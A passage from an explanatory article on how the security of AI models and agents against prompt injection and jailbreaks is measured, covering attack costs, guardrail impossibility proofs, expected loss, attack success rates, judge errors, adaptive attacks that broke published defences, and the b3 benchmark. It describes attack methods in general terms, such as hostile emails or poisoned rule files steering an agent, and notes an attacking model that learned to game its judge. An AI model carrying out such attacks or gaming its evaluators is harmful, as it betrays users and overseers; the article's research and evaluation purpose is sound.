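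Even a good estimate is harder to interpret for AI, because many customers use the same model. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 to find an email that works on the assistant, then sends that email to all 500 law offices that use the assistant. The cost per office is $40. The cost of discovery therefore needs to come with the number of places where the discovery can be reused. It also needs a date, because faster tools make the search cheaper.

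Unlike a success rate, this approach lets a buyer compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker would gain. Spending $6,000 to steal a list of cake orders is a poor investment, but a confidential merger document could be worth far more than that. But some attackers, such as a disgruntled employee, don't want money and may spend more on an attack than it earns them.

### A proved property

A proof can show that a particular event is impossible under stated assumptions. Amer and colleagues mention a verified operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. Such a proof covers only certain properties of one program and doesn't provide a general method for checking other programs.

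One of the most prominent results for AI is a negative one, Vassilev's claim that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against hostile prompts. He made the claim in Arlington, and it comes from his 2025 paper. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his article in May 2026.

Vassilev assumes that an organisation has a policy on which prompts to block, and defines security as the ability to withstand attacks meant to make the system break that policy. The attacks arrive as text through the prompt. His main theorem concerns an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. Another theorem covers real systems, which have a finite context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). He assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible hostile prompts, and notes that no organisation could test every string that fits in the window.

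The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a version by Gregory Chaitin, which is about how short a program can be if it is to output a given string. The argument for the ideal system goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "every program that outputs this hostile prompt is longer than n bits". There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and infinitely many hostile prompts, so the statement is true of some prompt.
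2. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one such prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through prompts and proofs until it finds a proof the checker accepts, and outputs the prompt.
3. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
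4. A program shorter than n bits has now output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement.

The unprovable statement is about how short a program describing a hostile prompt can be, whereas a guardrail has to recognise that the prompt is hostile. In the December 2025 version, Vassilev concludes directly from the theorem that some prompts will evade any policy, but he doesn't show why a guardrail would have to let a prompt through because that statement about it is unprovable. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is also finite, and no prompt can evade it. His definition of alignment excludes this guardrail by requiring that acceptable prompts get through, but the proof never uses that requirement. The proof therefore doesn't establish his practical conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right and the many successful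 attacks he cites support it.

Amer and colleagues prove a related result with clearer conditions. They consider a model that could output any string of text and a guard program that passes or blocks each output. A perfect guard blocks everything the policy forbids and passes everything else. They show that a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run is not. For example, a program might delete the user's files only if a calculation ends, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will end. If the policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

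*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar proof for guardrails between an agent and the computer it uses. It also shows that a finite blacklist always leaves out some dangerous programs. This result resembles Vassilev's claim but concerns lists of individual programs, whereas a single rule can cover infinitely many cases, such as every text containing a certain phrase.

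These theorems still allow useful defenses. According to Amer and colleagues, if outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, because the forbidden outputs form a finite list. However, no general method can produce the guard for every length, and their theorem doesn't cover how much computation the guard would need. An imperfect guard can still have a very low average error rate. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can search for such prompts first and update their rules.

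Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop it. The law office's requirement that no message leave without approval is such a ban, and some designs for whole systems use similar limits. A program that checks for approval doesn't have to judge whether an incoming email is hostile. But the guarantee covers only the specified actions. If the assistant can also send meeting invitations without approval, an attacker could get it to put part of a client's letter in a meeting's title.

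### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average harm over a period, usually in money. To calculate it, multiply the number of attacks by the share that succeed and by the average loss from each success. Unlike a success rate, it takes account of what is at stake, and it can reverse a ranking based on the other figures. Here are two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Open vulnerabilities | 12 | 2 |
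| Attacks that succeed | 20% | 1% |
| Loss per successful attack | $50 | $200,000 |
| Attacks per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $2,000,000 |

System B has fewer known flaws and resists attack far better, but its expected loss is 200 times as high. To match System A's expected loss, the owner would have to reduce the success rate of attacks from 1% to 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

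This doesn't make System A the better product. Suppose that A takes orders for a bakery, B handles a law office's settlements, and the two owners swap systems. The bakery's expected loss would fall from $10,000 to $500 a year, and the law office's would rise from $2 million to $40 million. Most of the difference in the table comes from where the systems run. An owner can use expected loss to see how much a deployment puts at risk, but a buyer comparing two products has to calculate it for both in the same setting.

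The number of attacks is usually the hardest part to estimate. Attackers choose their targets, so a bakery and a law office won't necessarily each face 1,000 attacks a year. If System B faced only five, its expected loss would also be $10,000, but this average doesn't show how different the two owners' experiences would be. System B would have no successful attacks in about 95% of years and would lose at least $200,000 in each of the others, which could ruin a small office.

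Critics of risk analysis have long complained that nobody knows the probability of many attacks. Herley replies that people who reject such estimates still make subjective judgments when they decide which safeguards seem most plausible. He also argues that probabilities are useful in practice because realistic attackers have limited knowledge and need resources to change methods. An organisation that estimates probabilities can at least write its guesses down and correct them later.

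Insurers have less history to learn from with AI systems, and many customers can have losses at once. If one malicious email works against the assistant, 500 law offices may all have losses in the same year, so an insurer couldn't rely on premiums from unaffected offices to cover the claims.

Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on expected loss that doesn't depend on how accurate a guard is in ordinary use. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the probability that such a use gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss when that happens. If no loss is negative, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. For example, if one use in 10,000 is hostile, half of those succeed and each success costs at least $1,000, the expected loss is at least 5 cents per use, or $50,000 over a million uses. Anyone who uses this bound still has to justify the values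 they assume for α, σ and λ.

Some developers now want to measure the last of these more carefully. In July 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark for the outcomes and impact of a jailbreak. A simple success rate counts a jailbreak that produces a rude poem the same as one that produces working malware, even though the malware is far more harmful.

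### Maturity of the security process

A buyer can also look at how a company works. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) records what companies do to make their software secure, such as training their developers or listing the outside components in a product. The latest edition, the *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) from the software security company Black Duck, covers 111 organisations. Black Duck says the model documents 128 activities. The model includes an activity only if multiple organisations perform it, so BSIMM describes what companies do rather than what they should do.

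McGraw, Migues and West called the model a "measuring stick" in *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9* and advised companies to compare their own efforts with everyone else's. If the email firm performs 45 of the activities, it can see which of the others are common among its peers and decide whether any would make sense for it. The number 45 describes the firm's programme, so it would be the same for every product the programme covers.

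McGraw's research group, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), published *No Security Meter for AI* in May 2026. BIML's comparison with 1998 is part of an argument about how measurement matures. Software security engineers first attacked finished programs, then analysed the code, then the risks in a program's design, and eventually the processes of whole companies, as BSIMM does. BIML places AI security at the start of this sequence and thinks a similar progression will probably work for AI.

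BIML gives two reasons for not relying on benchmark scores in the meantime. It considers benchmarks a poor measure even of what AI models can do, partly because publishing a benchmark contaminates it. It also calls security an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts of a system work together, so testing one part can miss a flaw. The email assistant might still leak letters even if its model resisted every hostile email in a benchmark, because the firm gave the calendar plug-in access to the whole mailbox. A design review could find this flaw without staging an attack.

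BIML has carried out such reviews in general terms. It identified 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system in 2020 and 81 in large language models in 2024, and considered ten of the 81 the most important. These reviews give people a list of things to examine in a particular system rather than a score. BIML says there will be no security meter for AI whatever people do, even with better processes. In *On AI Security* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called BIML's work a "good report". McGraw helped create BSIMM, which is a reason to read BIML's praise for it with some caution, but this doesn't affect the criticism of benchmarks.

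A good process doesn't show that a product is secure. The email firm could train its developers, review its designs and keep excellent records, and still sell an assistant that forwards letters to strangers. The popularity of an activity doesn't show that it works, either. If 111 organisations all did something useless, BSIMM would record it as common practice. They could keep doing it for a long time because, as Herley argues, no evidence can show that a safeguard is unnecessary.

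Defenders of process measures can reply that a test covers only one version of a product and attacks that somebody has already thought of. The firm may change its model next month, and attackers will find new methods. A firm's process can give some evidence of how it will respond, such as whether anyone will notice a leak and whether the firm will test the new model before customers get it. But the firm's own 45 activities wouldn't cover the developer's process, which is the one that matters when a poisoned model passes every test.

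Evidence could settle part of the dispute. The claim that "firms that review their designs are more secure" is too vague to test. A testable version is that, over two years, email assistants from firms that review their designs will leak fewer letters than those from firms that don't. Researchers would need records of leaks as well as of the firms' activities. They would also have to allow for the possibility that firms with good processes detect more of their own leaks and so appear to leak more.

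## What an attack success rate measures

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on threats to AI agents and found that 66 gave an attack success rate or an equivalent score as their main result. The email firm's 3% is a rate of this kind, because six of its 200 hostile emails got a message out. That count is not in dispute, but the law office wants to know something more general, such as whether this assistant is less secure than a rival product whose maker advertises 1%.

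*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared, and argues that published comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Its examples are jailbreaks, but the reasoning also applies to prompt injection.

### The probability behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the attack success probability, which they write as α. Another set of 200 emails would probably give a slightly different rate, but α would be the same. Doctors treat survival rates similarly. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one, they care about these figures mainly as evidence about future patients.

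To define α, a tester needs what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criterion, s, takes the attacker's goal and the system's response and gives 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. For the email assistant, s is 1 if a message reaches an outside address without a user's approval.
- The distribution of goals, 𝒟, describes what attackers might want and how likely each goal is. Attackers might try to get merger documents more often than lunch invitations.
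- The conditions, C, cover what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has and how many tries the attacker gets.

The attack success probability is the chance that an attacker working under C achieves a goal drawn at random from 𝒟, where s defines success. In a real test, evaluators have to use a judge in place of s and a finite list of goals in place of 𝒟. The judge may misapply the criterion, and the listed goals may differ from those of real attackers.

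Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, it makes little sense to compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures the probability it is meant to measure. Both conditions can hold even when the definition being measured is bad. A tester could define an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure this perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

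An attack success rate is usually the percentage of the attacker's goals that were achieved, not the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so its name is misleading. If each of the firm's 200 emails was an attempt to obtain a different letter and 6 succeeded, the rate is 3%. If all 200 were attempts to obtain the same letter, the same 6 successes give a rate of 100%, because the attacker had only one goal and achieved it.

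Chance also affects the result. For 6 successes in 200, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the rival's 1% came from 2 successes in 200, its interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, so the two products could well be equally secure. Testing more emails would narrow both intervals.

### Repeated tries

The software around a model usually picks each word partly at random, so an attacker who fails can try again. If an attack has probability p of working on each independent try, the probability that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1% and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98.

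The number 392 comes from a comparison of two jailbreak methods by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang's team reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method on Meta's Llama 2 13B-chat, compared with 0.31 for an established method called GCG. For each harmful request, they sampled eight replies under each of 49 model settings, for a total of 392. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they refined the attack over 500 steps but generated only one reply at the end.

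The 0.89 figure estimates how often the best of 392 replies succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single reply does. Huang's method may still be better, but these figures don't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of GCG's 500 intermediate versions and count GCG as successful if any of them worked.

They also measured how often an attacker could succeed by repetition alone, using 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues that had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. In that study, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of the requests when asked once, without any jailbreak. Chouldechova's team made each request 50 times, with a setting that makes replies much more random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others had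 stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But someone who proposes a new jailbreak and gives it many tries should first show that it beats plain repetition.

A single-try success rate doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from repetition, which depends on how the successes are spread across goals. Suppose each of the firm's 200 emails has a different goal and a 3% chance of working each time the assistant reads it. An attacker who sent every email 50 times would achieve about 78% of the goals. If six of the emails always worked and the other 194 never did, the attacker would achieve 3% of the goals whether they sent each email once or 50 times.

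Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeated part of Huang's experiment with 100 requests. As they made the replies more random, the single-try rate stayed at about 20%, except at the highest settings. The rate for the best of 49 tries rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

A best-of-392 rate is reasonable if the attacker can make 392 tries. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot at home may well have the patience for that, or a program to automate it, but a stranger who sends 392 odd emails to the same law office might attract attention. The number of tries is part of the test conditions, so two products' rates are comparable only if testers allowed the same number for both.

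### Errors in the goals and the judging

A rate can also be wrong because some of the test's requests don't break the rules they were meant to break. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to break the usage rules of major AI companies, but one request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They concluded that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. In some of Chu's categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of requests without any jailbreak, perhaps only because the requests were harmless.

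The same problem affects comparisons between categories. If a model has a higher attack success rate for adult content than for crime, the requests for adult content may just have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

The judge's mistakes affect the rate in a way that a simple formula describes:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

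E(ASR) is the attack success rate that the test would give on average, and α is the true probability of success. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge counts as successes. The formula assumes one try per goal and a judge whose error rates are the same for every goal.

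Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally easy to attack. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but one system appears much less secure. The error rates in this table follow from their figures:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real successes that the judge counts (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Real failures that the judge counts as successes (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
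| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For chatbot A, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The judge misses more of A's successes and raises more false alarms about B, and these errors cause the entire difference of 14 percentage points. A tester who knows the error rates can recover the true success rate by rearranging the formula: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. But the tester has to estimate the error rates separately for each system, usually by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

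False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the email assistant's true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. The average measured rate would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or about 2.9%. That is almost three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the successes the judge counted would be false alarms.

Judges do differ this much in practice. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge that followed fixed rules gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using ChatGPT as the judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

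Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested this by giving the same replies to eight automatic judges. They attacked two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and collected 520 replies from each. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found nearly equal success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. But one judge gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, so a researcher who used only one of these judges could have named either model the more secure.

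Some of these disagreements were about what counts as harm. For example, the judge that favoured Llama 3 missed 14 replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Others were errors. The judge that favoured Llama 2 often flagged refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The attack success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

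Still, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and all eight scored a much stronger attack higher than this one, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge is therefore most likely to matter when two rates are close. The hand labels are only a reference point, because one person made them using one definition.

Many researchers don't say which definition of harm they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks of this kind and found that 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let the judging program decide what counted as harmful. The email firm has an easier task, because it can check in a mail log whether a message was sent outside the firm.

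### Static and adaptive tests

The firm wrote its 200 emails in advance and didn't change them in response to the assistant's behaviour, so its test is static. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared static and adaptive tests of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

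The 12 defences worked in four ways. Some added instructions that reminded the model of its real task, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some used a separate program to filter out hostile text, and some relied on a hidden check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. One used calculations on the model's internal workings, one trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress, and one ran a search program that kept its most promising attempts and varied them. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

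The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the originally reported rates were near zero. For example, Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as handling email. The search program raised that rate to 96%.

The next table shows results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack was a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. The search program had up to 800 tries in each of 80 scenarios.

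| Defence | Static attack succeeded | Search program succeeded | Median tries when it succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
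| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect on the static test. The static attack never worked on a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the seven defences. A buyer who saw only those results would have had no reason to prefer any of the eight versions, but the search program's success rate against those versions ranged from 47% to 81%.

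However, the headline figure of 90% also depends partly on the model, since the attack success rate didn't reach that level on any version of GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that attacks with a larger budget would break it too, but they didn't test this. They also left out defences in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. Attacks on these would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios, though such defences suit only some tasks. The study is strong evidence against 12 particular defences and against static testing, but it doesn't show that every possible defence fails.

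The competition's results also depend heavily on the unit of counting. In one challenge, only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet according to Nasr and colleagues, participants beat every challenge in the study. An average over all submissions includes those from beginners and from people who sent the same thing repeatedly, so it is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do.

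The participants and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the program had a single run. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Adaptive tests also make judging harder, because an automatic attacker may learn to fool the judge instead of the defence. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the same text many times, which revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks by hand.

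### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence was effective, not how hard it was to break. Security researchers commonly assume that an attacker knows how a system works and has ample resources, so that a good result reflects the defence rather than the attacker's limitations. By this standard, a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of processors for a day.

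One argument for this standard is that attackers often need few resources anyway. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the model and the defence. *PIArena* (2026) reports an adaptive attack that needed an average of one or two rounds, and about eight seconds per example, against most defences on one set of question-answering tasks. The most resistant defence took 4.6 rounds. An attacker can also reuse a working email against every office that has the assistant.

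The standard is less useful for choosing a product, because if nearly every product fails, the bakery can't tell which one to buy. The test may also give the attacker information that a real one would lack. The search program had access to the agent's responses and, when it attacked a filter, the filter's confidence score. A stranger who emails the law office sees neither, and someone would probably notice 800 hostile emails. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

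How many attempts a test of the email assistant should allow depends largely on whether attackers can practise. If anyone can buy a subscription, the stranger can set up a mailbox, try 800 emails on it in private and send the law office only the one that works. An adaptive test with many attempts is then realistic, even for a product with modest customers. If the firm had built the assistant for one office and nobody else could get a copy, a test with only a few emails might be more realistic.

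A tester can report success rates for a range of budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) defines ASR@B as the share of goals that an attacker achieves within B calls to the target system, and plots it for every value of B up to a limit. Buyers can then decide for themselves how much slower successes matter, so the bakery might look at the rate after 10 calls and the law office at the rate after 1,000. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) produces a single number by giving less credit to successes that take more steps. A single number is convenient, but someone has to choose how much less credit to give, and a buyer who worries about patient attackers may want a different choice.

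Budgets also make it possible to describe a defence that is good but not perfect. *SecPO* (2026) introduces a training method of the same name and tests it on 80 AgentDojo examples, allowing the attacker up to 800 tries at each. The attack succeeded on 81.3% of the examples against Qwen3.6-27B before this training and on 8.8% after it. Under the same protocol, it succeeded on 11.3% against GPT-5.5 and 90.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, although GPT-5.5 ran with higher reasoning effort. So strong adaptive attacks don't break every model. But 8.8% of 80 is only seven examples, the figures come from the paper that proposes the method, and an outsider might design a better attack.

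The cost of attacking the SecPO model depends heavily on how one calculates it. Successful attacks took 227 queries on average, compared with 26 for the untrained model, which makes the trained model look about nine times as costly to attack. These averages leave out all the failures. *TRACE* (2026) gives a formula that includes them:

cost per success = average effort per goal / attack success rate

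If every failed attack on the SecPO model used all 800 tries, the average was about 750 queries per goal. Dividing that by the success rate of 0.0875 gives roughly 8,600 queries per success. The same calculation gives about 210 for the untrained model, so by this estimate the trained model takes about 40 times as many queries to attack. This figure applies to an attacker who can't tell in advance which goals are achievable. An attacker who gives up early on hopeless goals would need fewer queries.

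An unqualified claim that a defence is robust should be tested against an attacker with nearly unlimited resources. Buyers usually need a narrower claim, that a product resists attackers with a particular budget and particular access. A static test can't support either claim, because its attacks weren't designed to get around the defence. It is still an inexpensive way for the firm to check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness.

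### Comparing published rates

Few of the figures in published papers can be used to compare products, because the papers often use different benchmarks. Shahriar and colleagues counted 124 benchmarks or datasets in the 86 papers they reviewed, and 93 of these appeared in only one paper. Of the 31 that appeared in more than one, only four were built exclusively to test the security of agents. To rank two defences from such papers, a buyer would have to test both again.

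Even results on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Nasr and colleagues reported a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, while *SecPO* reports 78.8%. Both tests used 80 examples and up to 800 tries. But in the earlier test, Meta-SecAlign was a version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while *SecPO* applies the same training method to Qwen3.6-27B. The tests also used different search programs. The second rate may be lower because Meta-SecAlign had become harder to break or because the attack was weaker.

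Identical attack success rates can also be misleading. Shahriar and colleagues point to two papers that both report an average of 84.30%, but one averaged over 13 models and the other over three areas of application, and they counted different events as successes. The choice of event can change the rate considerably. On the WASP benchmark, up to 85.7% of attacks diverted an agent, but only 16.7% achieved the attacker's final goal.

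An attack success rate also doesn't measure usefulness. An assistant that refused to read any email would have a rate of zero, but it couldn't help with email. In the table of Gemini results, PIGuard resisted the search program better than any other defence, but the agent completed only 39% of users' tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Of the 66 papers that reported a success rate or an equivalent score, only 19 also reported how useful the system remained under the same attack. Only 14 reported how much time the attack took or how many tokens (the units of text that models process) it used.

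### What a report should state

A tester who only wants to find weaknesses doesn't need a rate, because the six emails that worked are useful to the firm's engineers whatever percentage they represent. But if the firm advertises its 3% success rate, or the law office uses it to choose between products, the number needs an explanation.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, check that their goals fit the definition, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. Wan and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's exact instructions, version and cutoff, and suggest using more than one judge when comparing models. Shahriar and colleagues ask for the number of cases behind each rate, the success rate for the attacker's final goal, the system's usefulness under the same attack, and the resources needed for both attack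 and defence.

For the email assistant, a report that met these requests might contain the following:

| What to state | The email firm's answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | A message reaches an outside address without a user's approval; requests that the filter stops don't count |
| The goals | 200 letters, one for each hostile email, chosen by the firm |
| The attacker | A stranger who can only send email and knows nothing about the filter |
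| Adaptation and tries | None; the firm sent each email once |
| The system | The model's version, the standing instructions, the calendar plug-in and the outgoing filter, switched on |
| The judge | A program that reads the mail log, with its error rates from a sample that a person checked |
| The result | 6 of 200, or 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Usefulness | The share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed with the hostile emails in the mailbox |
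| Cost | The attacker's time and money for each success, and the delay and expense that the filter adds |

The firm could fill in most of these rows from its records. It would need new measurements for the last two, and for the judge's error rates if nobody had checked the program's decisions. The law office would see from the fourth row that the firm has not tested the assistant against attackers who try more than once.

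## Measuring the underlying model

The email firm's 3% applies to a model, its standing instructions and an outgoing filter together. A security score for each candidate model would have helped the firm choose which one to license before it built the assistant. Such a score is useful only if a model has some level of security of its own that carries over from one product to another. The b3 benchmark is an attempt to measure that security.

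### Separating the model from the software around it

Bazinska and colleagues split an agent into a model, m, and four pieces of ordinary software, which they call processing components and write together as f. In the email assistant, these make up the wrapper. The input processor (f_in) assembles the text that the model reads first, called the context, C₁, and the model turns it into an output, O₁. The processing function (f_proc) runs any tool that the output names and adds the result to the context. Each round follows the same two steps:

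Cₜ₊₁ = f_proc(Oₜ, Cₜ, t)

Oₜ₊₁ = m(Cₜ₊₁)

After every output, a stopping condition (f_stop) determines whether the system continues. Once it stops, a response processor (f_out) turns the last output into the reply the lawyer sees.

In this description, the model keeps no memory between calls, so everything it can use at step t is in Cₜ, even if the lawyer has been working with the assistant for an hour. A tester can therefore save one context and give it to many models without building the rest of the agent. Bazinska and colleagues call the saved context, together with an attack, a threat snapshot. It contains a description of the agent and its current state, the full context, a rule for inserting the attacker's text, and a rule for scoring the output from 0 to 1.

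Their main example is a coding assistant that reads rule files, in which a team of programmers sets out how it wants its code written. The snapshot works as follows:

1. A programmer asks for some code, and the input processor collects the request, the relevant files and the rule files.
2. The attacker has tampered with a rule file. It now tells the assistant to add a malicious package (a bundle of ready-made code) to every program.
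3. The tester saves the context that the model is about to read, leaving a gap where the attacker's text goes.
4. The tester fills the gap with an attack and calls the model once.
5. A judge checks whether the model added the package or planned to add it.

The test ends before anyone runs the code, so the result doesn't show whether a scanner or a careful colleague would have caught the package.

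### The b3 benchmark

The benchmark has ten invented applications. One of them, which resembles the law office's assistant, helps lawyers with research and can send email. The attacker hides instructions in a public court filing to make the application send protected witness information to an outside address.

Each application has three defence levels. The first has standing instructions with few security rules. The second has more detailed instructions and, where relevant, more harmless material in the context. The third is the first level plus a check, with the same model acting as the judge.

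To collect attacks, Bazinska and colleagues had 947 people play an online game in which each player attacked one of seven models. Players saw a score from 0 to 100 after each attempt and needed more than 75 to advance. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75. The researchers tried every successful attack on all seven models, ranked the attacks by average score, and kept the best seven for each level of each application, or 210 in total. These averaged 0.56 across models and levels, compared with 0.18 for the attacks in the public dataset.

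In the final test, each model faced the 21 attacks for each of the 10 applications, five times at each of the three levels. The model's vulnerability score is the average score of the resulting 3,150 outputs (10 × 21 × 3 × 5).

The researchers tested 34 models, most of them from 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on was the most secure. Reasoning means that a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Also with reasoning on, Grok 4 scored 0.20, GPT-5 scored 0.28 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.59. Reasoning lowered the score of most models that could run with or without it. The exceptions were two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. The researchers note that an earlier public competition had suggested the opposite about reasoning.

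Model size had no meaningful effect on security. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family, and were occasionally less secure. The two models that scored highest on a separate test of general ability ranked 8th and 14th for security.

Five of the seven researchers worked at Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems and would benefit if buyers believed models alone are insecure. The other two worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anyone can download the benchmark's code, but the researchers withheld their strongest attacks to limit misuse and stop developers from training against them. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method but can't check the published ranking exactly.

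### How rankings change with the attack

Bazinska and colleagues also checked how much the ranking depended on their own choices. Most of the ranking stayed the same when they selected the attacks differently or counted only the best attack on each application. They then had a model adapt the attacks to ten new scenarios. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the model adapted those attacks back to the original scenarios, the correlation was only 0.57, so rewriting the attacks changed the ranking even though the scenarios were the same.

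The researchers add that these two correlations are higher than those from about 97% and 90% of random rankings. Those percentages suggest the check covered only about seven models, since with 34 models a correlation of 0.57 would exceed those from more than 99.9% of random rankings.

Mostly the same models ranked best and worst at every defence level, but the rankings changed with the type of task. They depended on whether the attacker typed into the chat or hid instructions in a document, and whether the attacker aimed to change the model's reply or its use of tools.

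An experiment by Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, isolates one such difference. They gave 13 models the same hostile text in two places on the AgentDojo benchmark. In one version, the text was in the data that a tool returned. In the other, it was in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding what to call. Two of the models show how much this can matter:

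| Model | Attack success, text in the tool's data | Attack success, text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

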